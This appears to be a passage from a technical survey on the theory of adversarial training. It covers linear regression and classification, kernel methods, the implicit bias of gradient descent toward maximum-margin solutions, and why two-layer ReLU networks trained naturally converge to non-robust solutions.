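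Ribeiro and colleagues analyze a model trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations and then tested on $\ell_\infty$ ones. Its vulnerability to the $\ell_\infty$ perturbations depends on $\|w\|_1$, but training controlled only $\|w\|_2$. In $d$ dimensions $\|w\|_1$ can be as large as $\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2$, so the bound on the additional error grows with $\sqrt d$. For example, 10,000 equal weights of 0.01 have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1 and an $\ell_1$ norm of 100. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of size 0.01 changes the prediction by at most 0.01, but moving each feature by 0.01 can change it by 1.

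The effect of extra features on robustness also depends on whether the norms match. In the experiments of Ribeiro and colleagues, adding features made the minimum-norm interpolator more robust when they did, but it can make the interpolator less robust when the interpolator has minimum $\ell_2$ norm and the attack uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm. They also observed that, even with matching norms, the best training radius is not always the test-time attack radius.

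### Extension to kernels

Kernel methods carry some of this theory over to nonlinear models. A kernel method maps each input $x$ to a vector of features $\phi(x)$, possibly of infinite dimension, and fits a linear model $f$ to those features. An adversary who perturbs $x$ then causes a complicated change in $\phi(x)$, and the inner maximum usually has no simple formula. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary perturb the feature vector directly instead. The robust loss regains its earlier form,

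$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(|y_i - f(x_i)| + \varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\right)^2 ,$$

where $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ is the length of the weight vector in feature space. This loss is an upper bound on the loss from any input perturbation that moves the feature vector by at most $\varepsilon$, because the direct adversary can imitate every such perturbation and may have further options.

The subgradient argument applies here too. If the feature vectors of the training inputs are linearly independent, as they are for distinct inputs under the Gaussian kernel, adversarial training again returns the minimum-norm interpolator for any perturbation radius up to some positive threshold. The explicit $\ell_2$ formula still gives this threshold, with the matrix of kernel values in place of $XX^\top$. The adversarial and natural objectives therefore share a solution for small perturbations of the features,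 even when the model is a nonlinear function of its input. The argument does not cover perturbations of the input itself.

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues compared training methods on an abalone dataset, scoring them by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the labels that a model explains. Kernel ridge regression scored 0.57 on unperturbed data but $-0.16$ when an attacker could move each input feature by 0.1, which is worse than always predicting the average. Adversarial training in feature space with radius 0.1 raised the score under attack to 0.30 but lowered the score on unperturbed data to 0.38. With radius 0.01, the scores were 0.18 under attack and 0.56 without one, so the smaller radius gained a good part of the robustness while losing almost no accuracy. Training directly on perturbed inputs did little better than ridge regression under the same attack, with scores of $-0.14$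 and $-0.11$ for the two versions they tried. They suspect this is because the feature-space problem is easier to optimise.

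## Linear classification: which separating direction is chosen

A linear classifier labels an input by the sign of $w^\top x$, so it fits a training example whenever $y_i w^\top x_i$ is positive. If the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector fits all of them, the natural solution set contains every such vector. With the squared loss, adversarial training could leave this set even when the set contained a robust fit, but with the usual classification losses it stays inside the set when the perturbation radius is below a certain threshold. The perturbation norm and the optimiser then determine which separating direction it reaches.

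### Why only the direction matters

The logistic loss on one example, $\log(1+\exp(-y\,w^\top x))$, is positive for any finite weights. If $w$ separates the data, the loss of $tw$ falls toward zero as $t$ grows, so no finite weight vector minimizes the loss, as *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains. The weights grow without limit during training, so only their direction $w/\|w\|_2$ can converge, and the predicted labels depend only on that direction.

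Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that natural gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest $\ell_2$ margin, the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The exponential loss $\exp(-y\,w^\top x)$, which is almost equal to the logistic loss for well-classified examples, shows why. Each gradient step adds a multiple of

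$$\sum_i \exp(-y_i w^\top x_i)\, y_i x_i$$

to the weights. If $y_i w^\top x_i$ is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first counts about 22,000 times as much as the second. Doubling the weights squares that ratio. In the long run only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, contribute to the sum, and the direction of $w$ becomes a positive combination of them. This is the optimality condition for the problem

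$$\min_w \|w\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i w^\top x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i,$$

which defines the hard-margin support vector machine. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares its role here to that of the minimum-norm interpolator in regression.

Convergence is very slow. After $t$ steps the loss is roughly $1/t$, so the weights have a length of only about $\log t$, and the error in their direction shrinks like $1/\log t$. Halving that error requires squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why it can help to continue training long after the training error reaches zero.

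### Perturbations measured in the $\ell_2$ norm

As in regression, the worst perturbation shifts the prediction by $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm $\|w\|_*$, so the robust exponential loss on one example is $\exp(-y_i w^\top x_i + \varepsilon\|w\|_*)$. Under $\ell_2$ perturbations, dividing the exponent by $\|w\|_2$ shows that the adversary reduces every margin of every separating classifier by exactly $\varepsilon$, so the same classifier still has the largest margin.

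Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin that any linear classifier achieves on the training data, measured in the perturbation norm. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that for $\ell_2$ perturbations with $\varepsilon < \gamma$, adversarial training by gradient descent converges to the same direction as natural training. In the two-point example of the previous section, that direction is $(1,-2,0)$, with a margin of 0.89 on both points. At a radius of 0.8, adversarial training with the exponential loss therefore keeps the robust fit, which it lost with the squared loss.

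For radii above $\gamma$, no linear classifier fits the training data robustly. Li and colleagues show that the robust loss then has a unique finite minimiser, which also minimises the natural loss plus a multiple of $\|w\|_*$. This minimiser does not necessarily separate the unperturbed data.

#### How much faster adversarial training converges

Adversarial training has the same limit as natural training, but Li and colleagues prove that it can approach that limit at a rate of about $1/\sqrt T$ in the number of steps $T$, compared with $1/\log T$ for natural training. Near the maximum-margin direction, the robust loss is roughly $\exp(-(\gamma-\varepsilon)\|w\|_2)$, so it falls to $1/t$ when the weights reach a length of about $(\log t)/(\gamma-\varepsilon)$. A larger $\varepsilon$ therefore requires longer weights. The component of $w$ that points away from the maximum-margin direction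 stays bounded as the weights grow, so longer weights give a more accurate direction.

For a fixed radius this gains only a constant factor. Li and colleagues obtain the faster rate by letting the radius approach $\gamma$ as the planned number of steps $T$ grows, with a gap $\gamma-\varepsilon$ of order $\sqrt{(\log T)/T}$. Using the result therefore requires knowing the margin very precisely in advance. The proof also assumes that the support vectors span the whole input space, which is impossible when there are more features than examples, although one could restrict the argument to the span of the training inputs.

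Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how long training takes to guarantee a margin of $\varepsilon$. Natural gradient descent may need a number of steps exponential in $1/(\gamma-\varepsilon)$, while adversarial training with gradient steps needs only polynomially many. The gradient steps are essential, because if each round instead picks an arbitrary separator of the original data and all adversarial examples so far, the margin can remain small for a number of rounds exponential in the dimension, even with two training points.

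Natural training can also be made faster without perturbations. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), Nacson, Lee and colleagues proved a rate of $(\log t)/\sqrt t$ for natural gradient descent with the exponential loss, using step sizes that grow to compensate for the vanishing gradients. The slow rate therefore comes from taking small, fixed steps on a loss that flattens out, and adversarial training is one of several ways to avoid it.

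### Other norms and the mixed-norm margin

Under other perturbation norms, the adversary reduces the $\ell_2$ margins of different classifiers by different amounts, because $\|w\|_*/\|w\|_2$ depends on the direction of $w$. Li and colleagues prove that adversarial training by gradient descent then converges to the direction that solves

$$\max_{\|w\|_2 = 1}\; \min_i \left(y_i w^\top x_i - \varepsilon\|w\|_*\right).$$

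Geometrically, one places a ball of permitted perturbations around every training example and looks for the boundary with the greatest $\ell_2$ distance from the balls. The perturbation norm fixes the shape of the balls, while the distance to them remains Euclidean because gradient descent is the optimiser. The same direction solves

$$\min_w\; \|w\|_2 + \eta\|w\|_* \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i w^\top x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i,$$

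for some positive $\eta$ that depends on $\varepsilon$ and the data. The quantity to minimise is a mixture of two norms, so Li and colleagues call the solution a maximum mixed-norm margin classifier.

The theorem assumes separable data, the exponential loss, inputs of $\ell_2$ length at most 1, initialization at zero, a constant and sufficiently small step size after the first step, and a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ below $\gamma$. It bounds the directional error at order $(\log n)/(\log t)$, without the faster convergence proved for $\ell_2$ perturbations. The resulting classifier has a margin of at least $\varepsilon$ in the perturbation norm. As $\varepsilon$ approaches $\gamma$, this classifier approaches the one with the largest margin in that norm.

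Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) later proved much faster rates in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*. For $\ell_s$ perturbations with $1 < s \le 2$, the gap between the mixed-norm margin and its maximum shrinks at order $(\log n)/T$ if the step size is inversely proportional to the current loss. Adding momentum improves this to $(\log n)/T^2$, and gives $(\log n)/T$ for finite $s$ above 2. The directional error shrinks as the square root of these rates. The fastest rates match the best ones known for natural training.

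These results require the radius to be below a half or a third of $\gamma_2/\|w^*\|_*$, where $w^*$ is the unit-length natural maximum-margin classifier and $\gamma_2$ is its $\ell_2$ margin. That ratio is the natural classifier's margin in the perturbation norm, so at every radius the theorems cover, the natural direction already fits the data robustly, and adversarial training converges quickly to a different direction that also does.

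For radii below $\gamma$, the adversarial limit is a robust fit, so it belongs to the natural solution set. Under $\ell_2$ perturbations, it is the separator that gradient descent reaches in natural training, but under other norms it is usually a different one.

### A two-feature example

In a simple example with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the training data are $x = (2,1)$ with label 1 and $-x$ with label $-1$. Both points have $yx = (2,1)$, so any weights with $2w_1 + w_2 > 0$ separate them. Natural gradient descent from the origin adds a multiple of $(2,1)$ at every step, so the weights keep pointing in that direction.

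While both weights are positive, the worst perturbation lowers each entry of $yx$ by $\varepsilon$, so each step of adversarial training adds a multiple of $(2-\varepsilon,\, 1-\varepsilon)$ to the weights. The first step is an exception because a perturbation has no effect on the loss when the weights are zero, but that step's effect on the direction shrinks as the weights grow. For $\varepsilon < 1$, the limiting direction is therefore $(2-\varepsilon,\, 1-\varepsilon)$.

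At $\varepsilon = 1$ the second entry reaches zero. The second weight then stops growing while the first continues, so the direction tends to $(1,0)$. When $1 < \varepsilon < 2$, each step lowers the second weight if it is positive. If it becomes negative, the worst perturbation changes sign and the next steps raise it. The second weight therefore hovers around zero, and the direction is again $(1,0)$. When $\varepsilon \geq 2$, no linear classifier can withstand the perturbations.

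The $\ell_\infty$ distance from either example to the boundary is $(2w_1+w_2)/(|w_1|+|w_2|)$. The limits compare as follows:

| Training by gradient descent | Direction | $\ell_\infty$ distance | $\ell_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | $(2,1)$ | 1.67 | 2.24 |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $(3,1)$ | 1.75 | 2.21 |
| Adversarial, $1 \le \varepsilon < 2$ | $(1,0)$ | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Adversarial training increases the $\ell_\infty$ distance but reduces the $\ell_2$ distance. It also changes the direction at smaller radii than robustness requires. The natural classifier withstands every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation smaller than 1.67, but adversarial training already chooses a different direction at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and ignores the second feature from $\varepsilon = 1$. The change turns a classifier that fails into one that succeeds only for radii from 1.67 up to 2.

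With the squared loss, the perturbation norm alone determined the solution, so the same input gave weights of $(0.5, 0)$ at every positive radius below 2. In classification, gradient descent's tendency towards a small $\ell_2$ norm also affects the limit, so the direction changes gradually with the radius.

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues found the same loss of weak features in a statistical setting. They studied support vector machines that allow some errors, on data whose features are independent given the label. At the robust optimum, every feature whose mean is no larger than the radius has zero weight. But alternating between computing the worst perturbations and completely refitting the model does not always find this optimum. In the two-feature example with $\varepsilon = 1.5$, positive weights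 lead to a perturbed input of $(0.5, -0.5)$. Completely refitting the model to this input makes the second weight negative, the next perturbed input is $(0.5, 2.5)$, and the following refit makes the weight positive again. The paper also reports an experiment on synthetic data in which a model trained this way had perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

### Changing the optimiser instead of the objective

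Steepest-descent methods choose the update that lowers the loss fastest for a given step length in some norm. The $\ell_2$ norm gives gradient descent, the $\ell_1$ norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm gives sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combines earlier results to show that, on separable data, natural training with each method converges to the classifier with the largest margin in the dual norm. Coordinate descent therefore gives maximal robustness to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, gradient descent to $\ell_2$ perturbations and sign descent to $\ell_1$ perturbations.

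In the two-feature example, the gradient of the natural loss always points along $(2,1)$, so coordinate descent changes only the first weight. It reaches $(1,0)$, the direction with the largest $\ell_\infty$ distance, without training on perturbed inputs. Adding a very small $\ell_1$ penalty to the natural loss also leads to $(1,0)$. Sign descent reaches $(1,1)$, whose $\ell_\infty$ distance of 1.5 is smaller than gradient descent's. Faghri and colleagues point out that these alternatives don't require choosing a radius, whereas adversarial training may need several attempts to find the radius that gives the most robust classifier.

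In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) prove that steepest descent in the $\ell_r$ norm on the robust exponential loss converges, in the limit of very small steps, to a robust separator with the smallest $\ell_r$ norm. Equivalently, it minimises a weighted sum of the $\ell_r$ norm and the dual of the perturbation norm over all natural separators, with more weight on the dual norm as the perturbation radius grows. If these two norms are the same, as they are for gradient descent with $\ell_2$ perturbations and coordinate descent with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, adversarial training does not change the limit. At the largest radius that still permits a robust fit, every steepest-descent optimiser reaches the same direction.

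How the model is parameterized also affects which separating direction gradient descent chooses. A diagonal linear network replaces each weight $w_j$ with a difference of squares, $u_j^2 - v_j^2$. It can represent the same classifiers, but gradient descent on $u$ and $v$ favours solutions where $w$ has a small $\ell_1$ norm. Tsilivis and colleagues prove convergence only to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, though they expect it to be the true minimum.

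### Robust separators on new data

A larger margin on the training examples does not guarantee fewer errors on new ones. Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent and coordinate descent on synthetic data with 512 features, using $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. When all the features were nonzero and relevant to the label, the two methods generalised about equally well after natural training. After adversarial training with few examples, the gap between training and test robust accuracy was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent, even though both methods could fit the training set robustly. Coordinate descent lost its advantage when the true classifier used many features but each input had few nonzero entries, so the best norm to favour depends on the data as well as on the attack.

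#### When the robust interpolator overfits

A classifier that fits the training data less closely can do better than the robust separator that gradient descent reaches. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, by Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues, shows this for data with no label noise. The inputs are Gaussian with independent features, and the label is the sign of the first feature, so the true weight vector is $(1,0,\dots,0)$. The number of features $d$ and the number of examples $n$ grow together at a fixed ratio, while the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. Training minimises the robust logistic loss plus a ridge penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$. As $\lambda$ tends to zero, the solution approaches the direction that gradient descent reaches without the penalty, called the robust max-$\ell_2$-margin interpolator.

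Their theorem gives exact formulas for the limiting error rates on unperturbed and attacked inputs. The formulas are too complicated to interpret directly, but evaluating them numerically shows that a classifier with a positive penalty makes fewer errors of both kinds than the interpolator. Simulations with 1,000 examples closely match these values. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar benefit, so training produces a better classifier before it reaches its limit.

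Ordinary $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of radius 0.1 introduce label noise, because they push about 8% of the training inputs across the true boundary. But the interpolator still did worse when Donhauser and colleagues repeated the analysis with perturbations orthogonal to the true weight vector, which cannot change the correct label.

Their explanation, a conjecture supported by simulations, is that the interpolator spreads its weights over too many features, which makes it vulnerable to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, as in Khoury's learning problem. A strong penalty keeps the weights small, in the range where the logistic loss is nearly linear, so training mainly increases the average margin over the examples. With a vanishing penalty, training increases the smallest margin instead. In high dimensions the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so raising the smallest margin requires adjusting for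 each example separately, which spreads weight over irrelevant features.

The true classifier's margin on an example is the absolute value of the first feature. This averages about 0.8, but the smallest of 1,000 such values is typically around 0.001, so maximising the smallest margin leads away from the true classifier. In the simulations, even flipping some of the training labels could reduce the interpolator's robust error, because with enough wrong labels no robust separator exists and training cannot maximise its margin. A well-chosen penalty still worked better than flipping labels.

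#### When overfitting is harmless

On other data, an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit even wrong labels with almost no loss of test accuracy, which is called benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) assumes that each input is $\tilde y\mu + \xi$, where $\tilde y$ is the true label, $\mu$ is a fixed signal vector and $\xi$ is random noise with independent entries. At most a fraction $\eta$ of the labels are wrong. The dimension must exceed both $n^2$ (up to a logarithmic factor) and a multiple of $n\|\mu\|_2^2$, and the radius must be small enough that the training data stay separable under attack.

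Gradient descent then fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Yet if $\|\mu\|_2$ grows like $d^r$ with $r$ above $1/4$ and at most $1/2$, the error on new data approaches $\eta$, both without an attack and under attacks of the radius used in training. For $\ell_p$ perturbations with $p > 2$, the result under attack also requires the radius to shrink as the dimension grows. No classifier can do much better than $\eta$, because that share of the test labels is also wrong.

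The proof shows that throughout training, no example's loss exceeds another's by more than a constant factor, so the mislabelled minority cannot dominate the updates. The signal $\mu$ accumulates over the correctly labelled majority, while the classifier memorises individual examples along nearly orthogonal directions that seldom matter for a new input. Chen and colleagues tested this with 50 training examples, 10% of them mislabelled. Training error was zero in every case. When $\|\mu\|_2$ was $d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, test error fell steadily towards 10% as the dimension $d$ increased. With the weaker signal $d^{0.2}$, it fell at first and then rose.

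The two theorems do not conflict, because they concern different data. Donhauser and colleagues keep $d/n$ fixed and put the whole signal in one feature of constant strength, so the weight on irrelevant features still adds error. Chen and colleagues assume far more features than examples and a signal that strengthens with the dimension, so the error from memorisation vanishes. Their theorem shows that, on such data, the separator that adversarial training selects from the natural solution set is close to the best classifier of any kind. On the sparse Gaussian data, Donhauser and colleagues found better classifiers outside that set, but reaching them required a penalty or early stopping.

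## ReLU networks: robust solutions that natural training does not reach

For a linear classifier under $\ell_2$ perturbations, natural training with gradient descent already converges to the most robust separator. On some datasets, two-layer ReLU networks trained with the same losses fit every example, but the examples can be misclassified after a small perturbation, even though other weights for the same architecture would fit them robustly. Gradient descent still increases a margin in these networks, but that margin measures the network's outputs relative to the size of its weights, and it can grow while the decision boundary moves closer to the data.

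### The margin in parameter space

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$, for some fixed $L$. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. A two-layer ReLU network also has it, with $L = 2$, even if the first layer has biases. As with linear classifiers, multiplying the weights $\theta$ by a positive number doesn't change the predicted classes, so they depend only on the direction of $\theta$.

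Let $\Phi(\theta; x)$ be the network's output, whose sign is the predicted class. The normalised margin is the smallest correct output on the training data, adjusted for the length of the weights:

$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i \, y_i\Phi(\theta; x_i)}{\|\theta\|_2^L} .$$

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that natural training tends to increase the normalised margin. They analyse gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the exponential and logistic losses. They mainly assume that the loss eventually becomes small enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on the loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. The theorem also covers gradient descent with finite steps,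 but only for smooth networks, which excludes ReLU networks.

The weights grow slowly, as they do for linear classifiers, reaching a length of order $(\log t)^{1/L}$ after time $t$. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs, the normalised margin reached about 0.00018 with a fixed learning rate and about 0.0012 with a learning rate that rose as the loss fell.

The theorem also describes where the direction of the weights ends up. Every limit direction is a stationary point of the problem

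$$\min_\theta \; \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i ,$$

which is the support vector machine problem with a network in place of the linear model. Stationary here means that $\theta$ satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. There must be numbers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ with

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i),$$

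and $\lambda_i$ must be zero for every example whose output exceeds the required 1. The weights are therefore a combination of gradients at the examples that only just meet the constraint.

The KKT conditions guarantee the largest possible margin for a linear model, but a network's constraints are not convex, so a point that satisfies the conditions may have a smaller margin. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that in many cases, including two-layer ReLU networks, the point that training reaches need not even be a local optimum. Natural training therefore tends towards large margins in parameter space but is not guaranteed to reach the largest.

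### Why a larger margin can mean a shorter distance

The normalised margin gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. In a two-layer network, moving the input by one unit of $\ell_2$ distance changes the output by at most $\|\theta\|_2^2/2$, so an example with output $\pm1$ is at least $2/\|\theta\|_2^2$ from the boundary. The actual distance can still fall while this bound rises. Lyu and Li suggest, based on the bound, that longer training may make networks more robust, and they observed noticeable improvements in $\ell_2$ robustness on both training and test images.

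Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example with $d$ training inputs in $d$ dimensions. Input $x_i$ has the value $\sqrt d$ in coordinate $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and half of the labels are positive. They compare two networks, each with one neuron per example:

- In the biased network, neuron $i$ computes $\max(0,\, 2x_i^\top x/d - 1)$ and contributes with the sign of $y_i$. It is active only near its own example.
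- In the unbiased network, neuron $i$ computes $\max(0,\, x_i^\top x/d)$.

A third network has only two neurons, one for each class, and the weights of each are the sum of that class's inputs divided by $d$. All three networks output exactly $y_i$ on every training example. The table compares them for $d = 100$, where each input has length 10 and any two are about 14 apart. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number doesn't change the function, so the table uses the scaling that makes $\theta$ shortest.

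| Network | $\|\theta\|_2^2$ | Distance the margin guarantees | Actual distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One biased neuron per example | 204 | 0.01 | at least 5 |
| One unbiased neuron per example | 20 | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| One neuron per class | 2.8 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The network with the best margin in parameter space has no biases and is the easiest to attack. Using biases makes the parameters larger, because each neuron needs a bias of $-1$ and larger incoming weights to overcome it. But the biases keep the other 99 neurons switched off when the input moves a little. Without them, every input lies exactly at the threshold of all the other neurons, so adding a small multiple of each of the 50 inputs with the opposite label activates 50 neurons at once, and their contributions add up. A perturbation of length $2\sqrt2$ takes the output from 1 to $-1$, however large $d$ is.

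### Nearly orthogonal data

Vardi and colleagues turn this example into a theorem about every solution gradient flow can reach. Their data consist of $m$ inputs of length $\sqrt d$ whose inner products are small compared with $d$, as they usually are for random directions in high dimensions.

#### A robust fit exists

Suppose no inner product between two inputs exceeds $cd$ in size, for some constant $c < 1$, and the network has at least $m$ neurons. Give each example its own neuron, with outgoing weight $y_j$ and

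$$w_j = \frac{2x_j}{d(1-c)}, \qquad b_j = -\frac{1+c}{1-c} .$$

The input to neuron $j$'s ReLU is then 1 at its own example and at most $-1$ at every other example. A perturbation of length $\tfrac{1-c}{4}\sqrt d$ changes these values by at most $\tfrac12$, so the right neuron stays on and the others stay off. The network therefore fits the training data and withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. No classifier can do better by more than a constant factor, because no two inputs are more than $2\sqrt d$ apart. For random inputs, the construction works with high probability even if $m$ is a large fixed power of $d$.

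#### Every reached solution is fragile

The negative result assumes that each class makes up at least a fixed share of the data and that

$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)},$$

where $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. Take any two-layer ReLU network, of any width, that satisfies the KKT conditions. Then a single vector

$$z = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \|z\|_2 \text{ of order } \sqrt{d/m},$$

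flips the whole training set. Subtracting $z$ from any positive example makes the output at most $-1$, and adding it to any negative example makes the output at least 1.

If the inputs are orthogonal and $m$ grows in proportion to $d$, the length of $z$ stays bounded while the achievable robustness grows like $\sqrt d$. For random inputs, the theorem holds for $m$ of order $\sqrt d/\log d$, and $z$ then has length about $d^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors.

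The proof rests on what the KKT conditions imply for individual neurons. If neuron $j$ has outgoing weight $v_j$, its incoming weights and bias must be

$$w_j = v_j\sum_i \lambda_i y_i s_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad b_j = v_j\sum_i \lambda_i y_i s_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the neuron is active on example $i$, 0 if it is inactive, and something in between at the threshold. Now consider the direction $u = \sum_l y_l x_l$. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the inner product $w_j^\top u$ is roughly $d\,v_j\sum_i\lambda_i s_{ij}$, which has the same sign as $v_j$ unless it is zero. Moving an input against $u$ therefore never raises the input to a neuron that votes for the positive class, and never lowers the input to one that votes for the negative class.

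The perturbation moves a positive example against $u$. Before the perturbation, the network's output on that example is exactly 1. If it were larger, the example's own coefficient $\lambda_i$ would be zero, and its output would have to come from small inner products with other examples. One of those examples would then need a coefficient so large that its own output exceeded 1, but that would force its coefficient to be zero, a contradiction.

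As the input moves, the positive neurons contribute no more than before. Some negative neurons may start out inactive, but their pre-activations cannot be far below zero, so a short move brings them all to the threshold. Any further movement lowers the output. The drop cannot be small, because the negative neurons must produce an output of $-1$ on every negative training example. A multiple of $u$ of order $1/m$ is enough to bring the output down to $-1$. Since $u$ has length about $\sqrt{md}$, the perturbation has length of order $\sqrt{d/m}$.

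#### What this means for Khoury's question

The natural solution set contains robust networks here, but natural gradient flow cannot converge to them. Other random starting points or a wider network don't help, because the theorem covers every KKT point. Starting from the robust network doesn't help either. Its weights can be scaled up, without changing any prediction, until the loss is low enough for the convergence theorem to apply. Natural training then converges to a KKT direction, where the shared perturbation works, though the logarithmic rates suggest that this could take very long.

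The vector $z$ depends only on the training data, so the same perturbation attacks every network that training could reach. Vardi and colleagues connect this with the familiar observations that one perturbation can often change a trained network's predictions on many images, and that a perturbation made for one network often works on another.

#### The limit on the size of the dataset

The bound on $m$ allows very few examples. For random inputs with 3,072 dimensions, the same as a CIFAR-10 image, a typical draw satisfies it only up to about eight examples. The 100 orthogonal inputs in the table also exceed the bound, which is 33 in their case. An extension relaxes this by applying the conditions only to examples whose output is exactly 1 at the KKT point. The rest of the dataset can then be arbitrarily large and contain clusters, but one has to know which examples end up at the margin.

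Vardi and colleagues tested larger datasets by experiment. They drew random inputs with random labels in $d$ dimensions, with $d$ from 100 to 1,000, and varied the number of examples $m$ from $d^{0.5}$ to $d^{1.5}$ (about 32 to 31,600 at $d = 1{,}000$). They trained networks of 1,000 neurons until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$. In every setting, one perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ flipped the predicted labels of all the examples near the margin, defined as those with outputs within 10% of the smallest, which made up at least 92% of the training set. With $m = d$, varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons hardly changed the size of the perturbation.

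This supports their conjecture that the size limit is an artefact of the proof. The result is weaker evidence that training missed a robust fit on the largest datasets, because the robust construction needs one neuron per example and these networks had far fewer neurons than examples. The theorem and the experiments also concern only training examples. With random labels, a network cannot learn anything that helps it classify new examples.

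### Clusters and averaged features

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro, 2023) extends the argument to unseen data by replacing individual examples with $k$ clusters whose centres are nearly orthogonal. A two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow then classifies almost all new examples correctly, but perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ can change its predictions, even though a network robust to perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ exists.

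Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that each neuron in the fragile network comes to point along the average of all the cluster centres in one class, like the two-neuron network in the table. If the centres have length 1 and the noise is small, such a network withstands perturbations up to a length of about $1/\sqrt k$, which is 0.32 for 10 clusters and 0.1 for 100. A network that detects each centre separately can withstand about $0.71$, half the distance between two centres, regardless of the number of clusters.

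#### Why gradient descent averages

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this conjecture. The cluster centres are exactly orthogonal and have length $\sqrt d$. Each example is a randomly chosen centre plus Gaussian noise, and its label depends only on the cluster. The noise is about as long as the centre, but it is spread over so many dimensions that it overlaps little with any centre. The network's second-layer weights are fixed, half positive and half negative, and gradient descent trains the first layer with the logistic loss.

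The theorem requires small initial weights, a small learning rate, at least order $k^7$ examples, and a dimension of at least order $k^{10}$. After a finite number of steps, every positive neuron's weights are close to the same multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and likewise for the negative neurons. The network then has nearly perfect clean accuracy but nearly zero accuracy under perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

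The proof tracks training from a small random initialisation. After one step, every positive neuron is active on every positive example and stays active, so the ReLU behaves like a linear function on these examples. Their losses also stay nearly equal, so each cluster contributes almost equally to each neuron's update. As a result, no neuron specialises in one cluster, and all of them learn the average of the clusters.

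The robust alternative gives each cluster a neuron with a bias that filters out the noise, and it withstands perturbations of length $\sqrt d/3$ on new data. For balanced classes, the proof uses a perturbation of length $4\sqrt{d/k}$ against the averaging network. This is shorter than $\sqrt d/3$ only if there are more than 144 clusters, so the proof shows a gap in robustness only in that case. The smaller critical radii of Min and Vidal suggest that the gap exists with far fewer clusters.

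Li and colleagues also trained networks on synthetic data with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions. Averaging appeared with 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 training examples, so more data did not remove it. It also appeared when the cluster centres had unequal lengths and when they were not quite orthogonal. But it depended on a small learning rate and small initial weights, which limits how much the theorem can explain about networks trained with larger values.

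#### Changing the activation

Averaging is a property of the architecture as well as of gradient descent. Min and Vidal replace the ReLU with

$$\frac{\max(0,\, w^\top x)^q}{\|w\|_2^{\,q-1}} .$$

For an input of length 1, this equals the plain ReLU output times the $(q-1)$th power of the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $x$. A neuron that points at the average of $K$ orthogonal centres has a cosine of $1/\sqrt K$ with each of them. At $q = 3$ its output is therefore $K$ times smaller than that of a plain ReLU, so a neuron gains much more by aligning with a single centre.

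Min and Vidal conjecture that gradient flow learns individual centres when $q$ is at least 3 but not too large, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments. Li and colleagues proved only the ReLU half of the conjecture. On real datasets, Min and Vidal found that two-layer networks with the new activation were much more robust than ReLU networks, without adversarial training.

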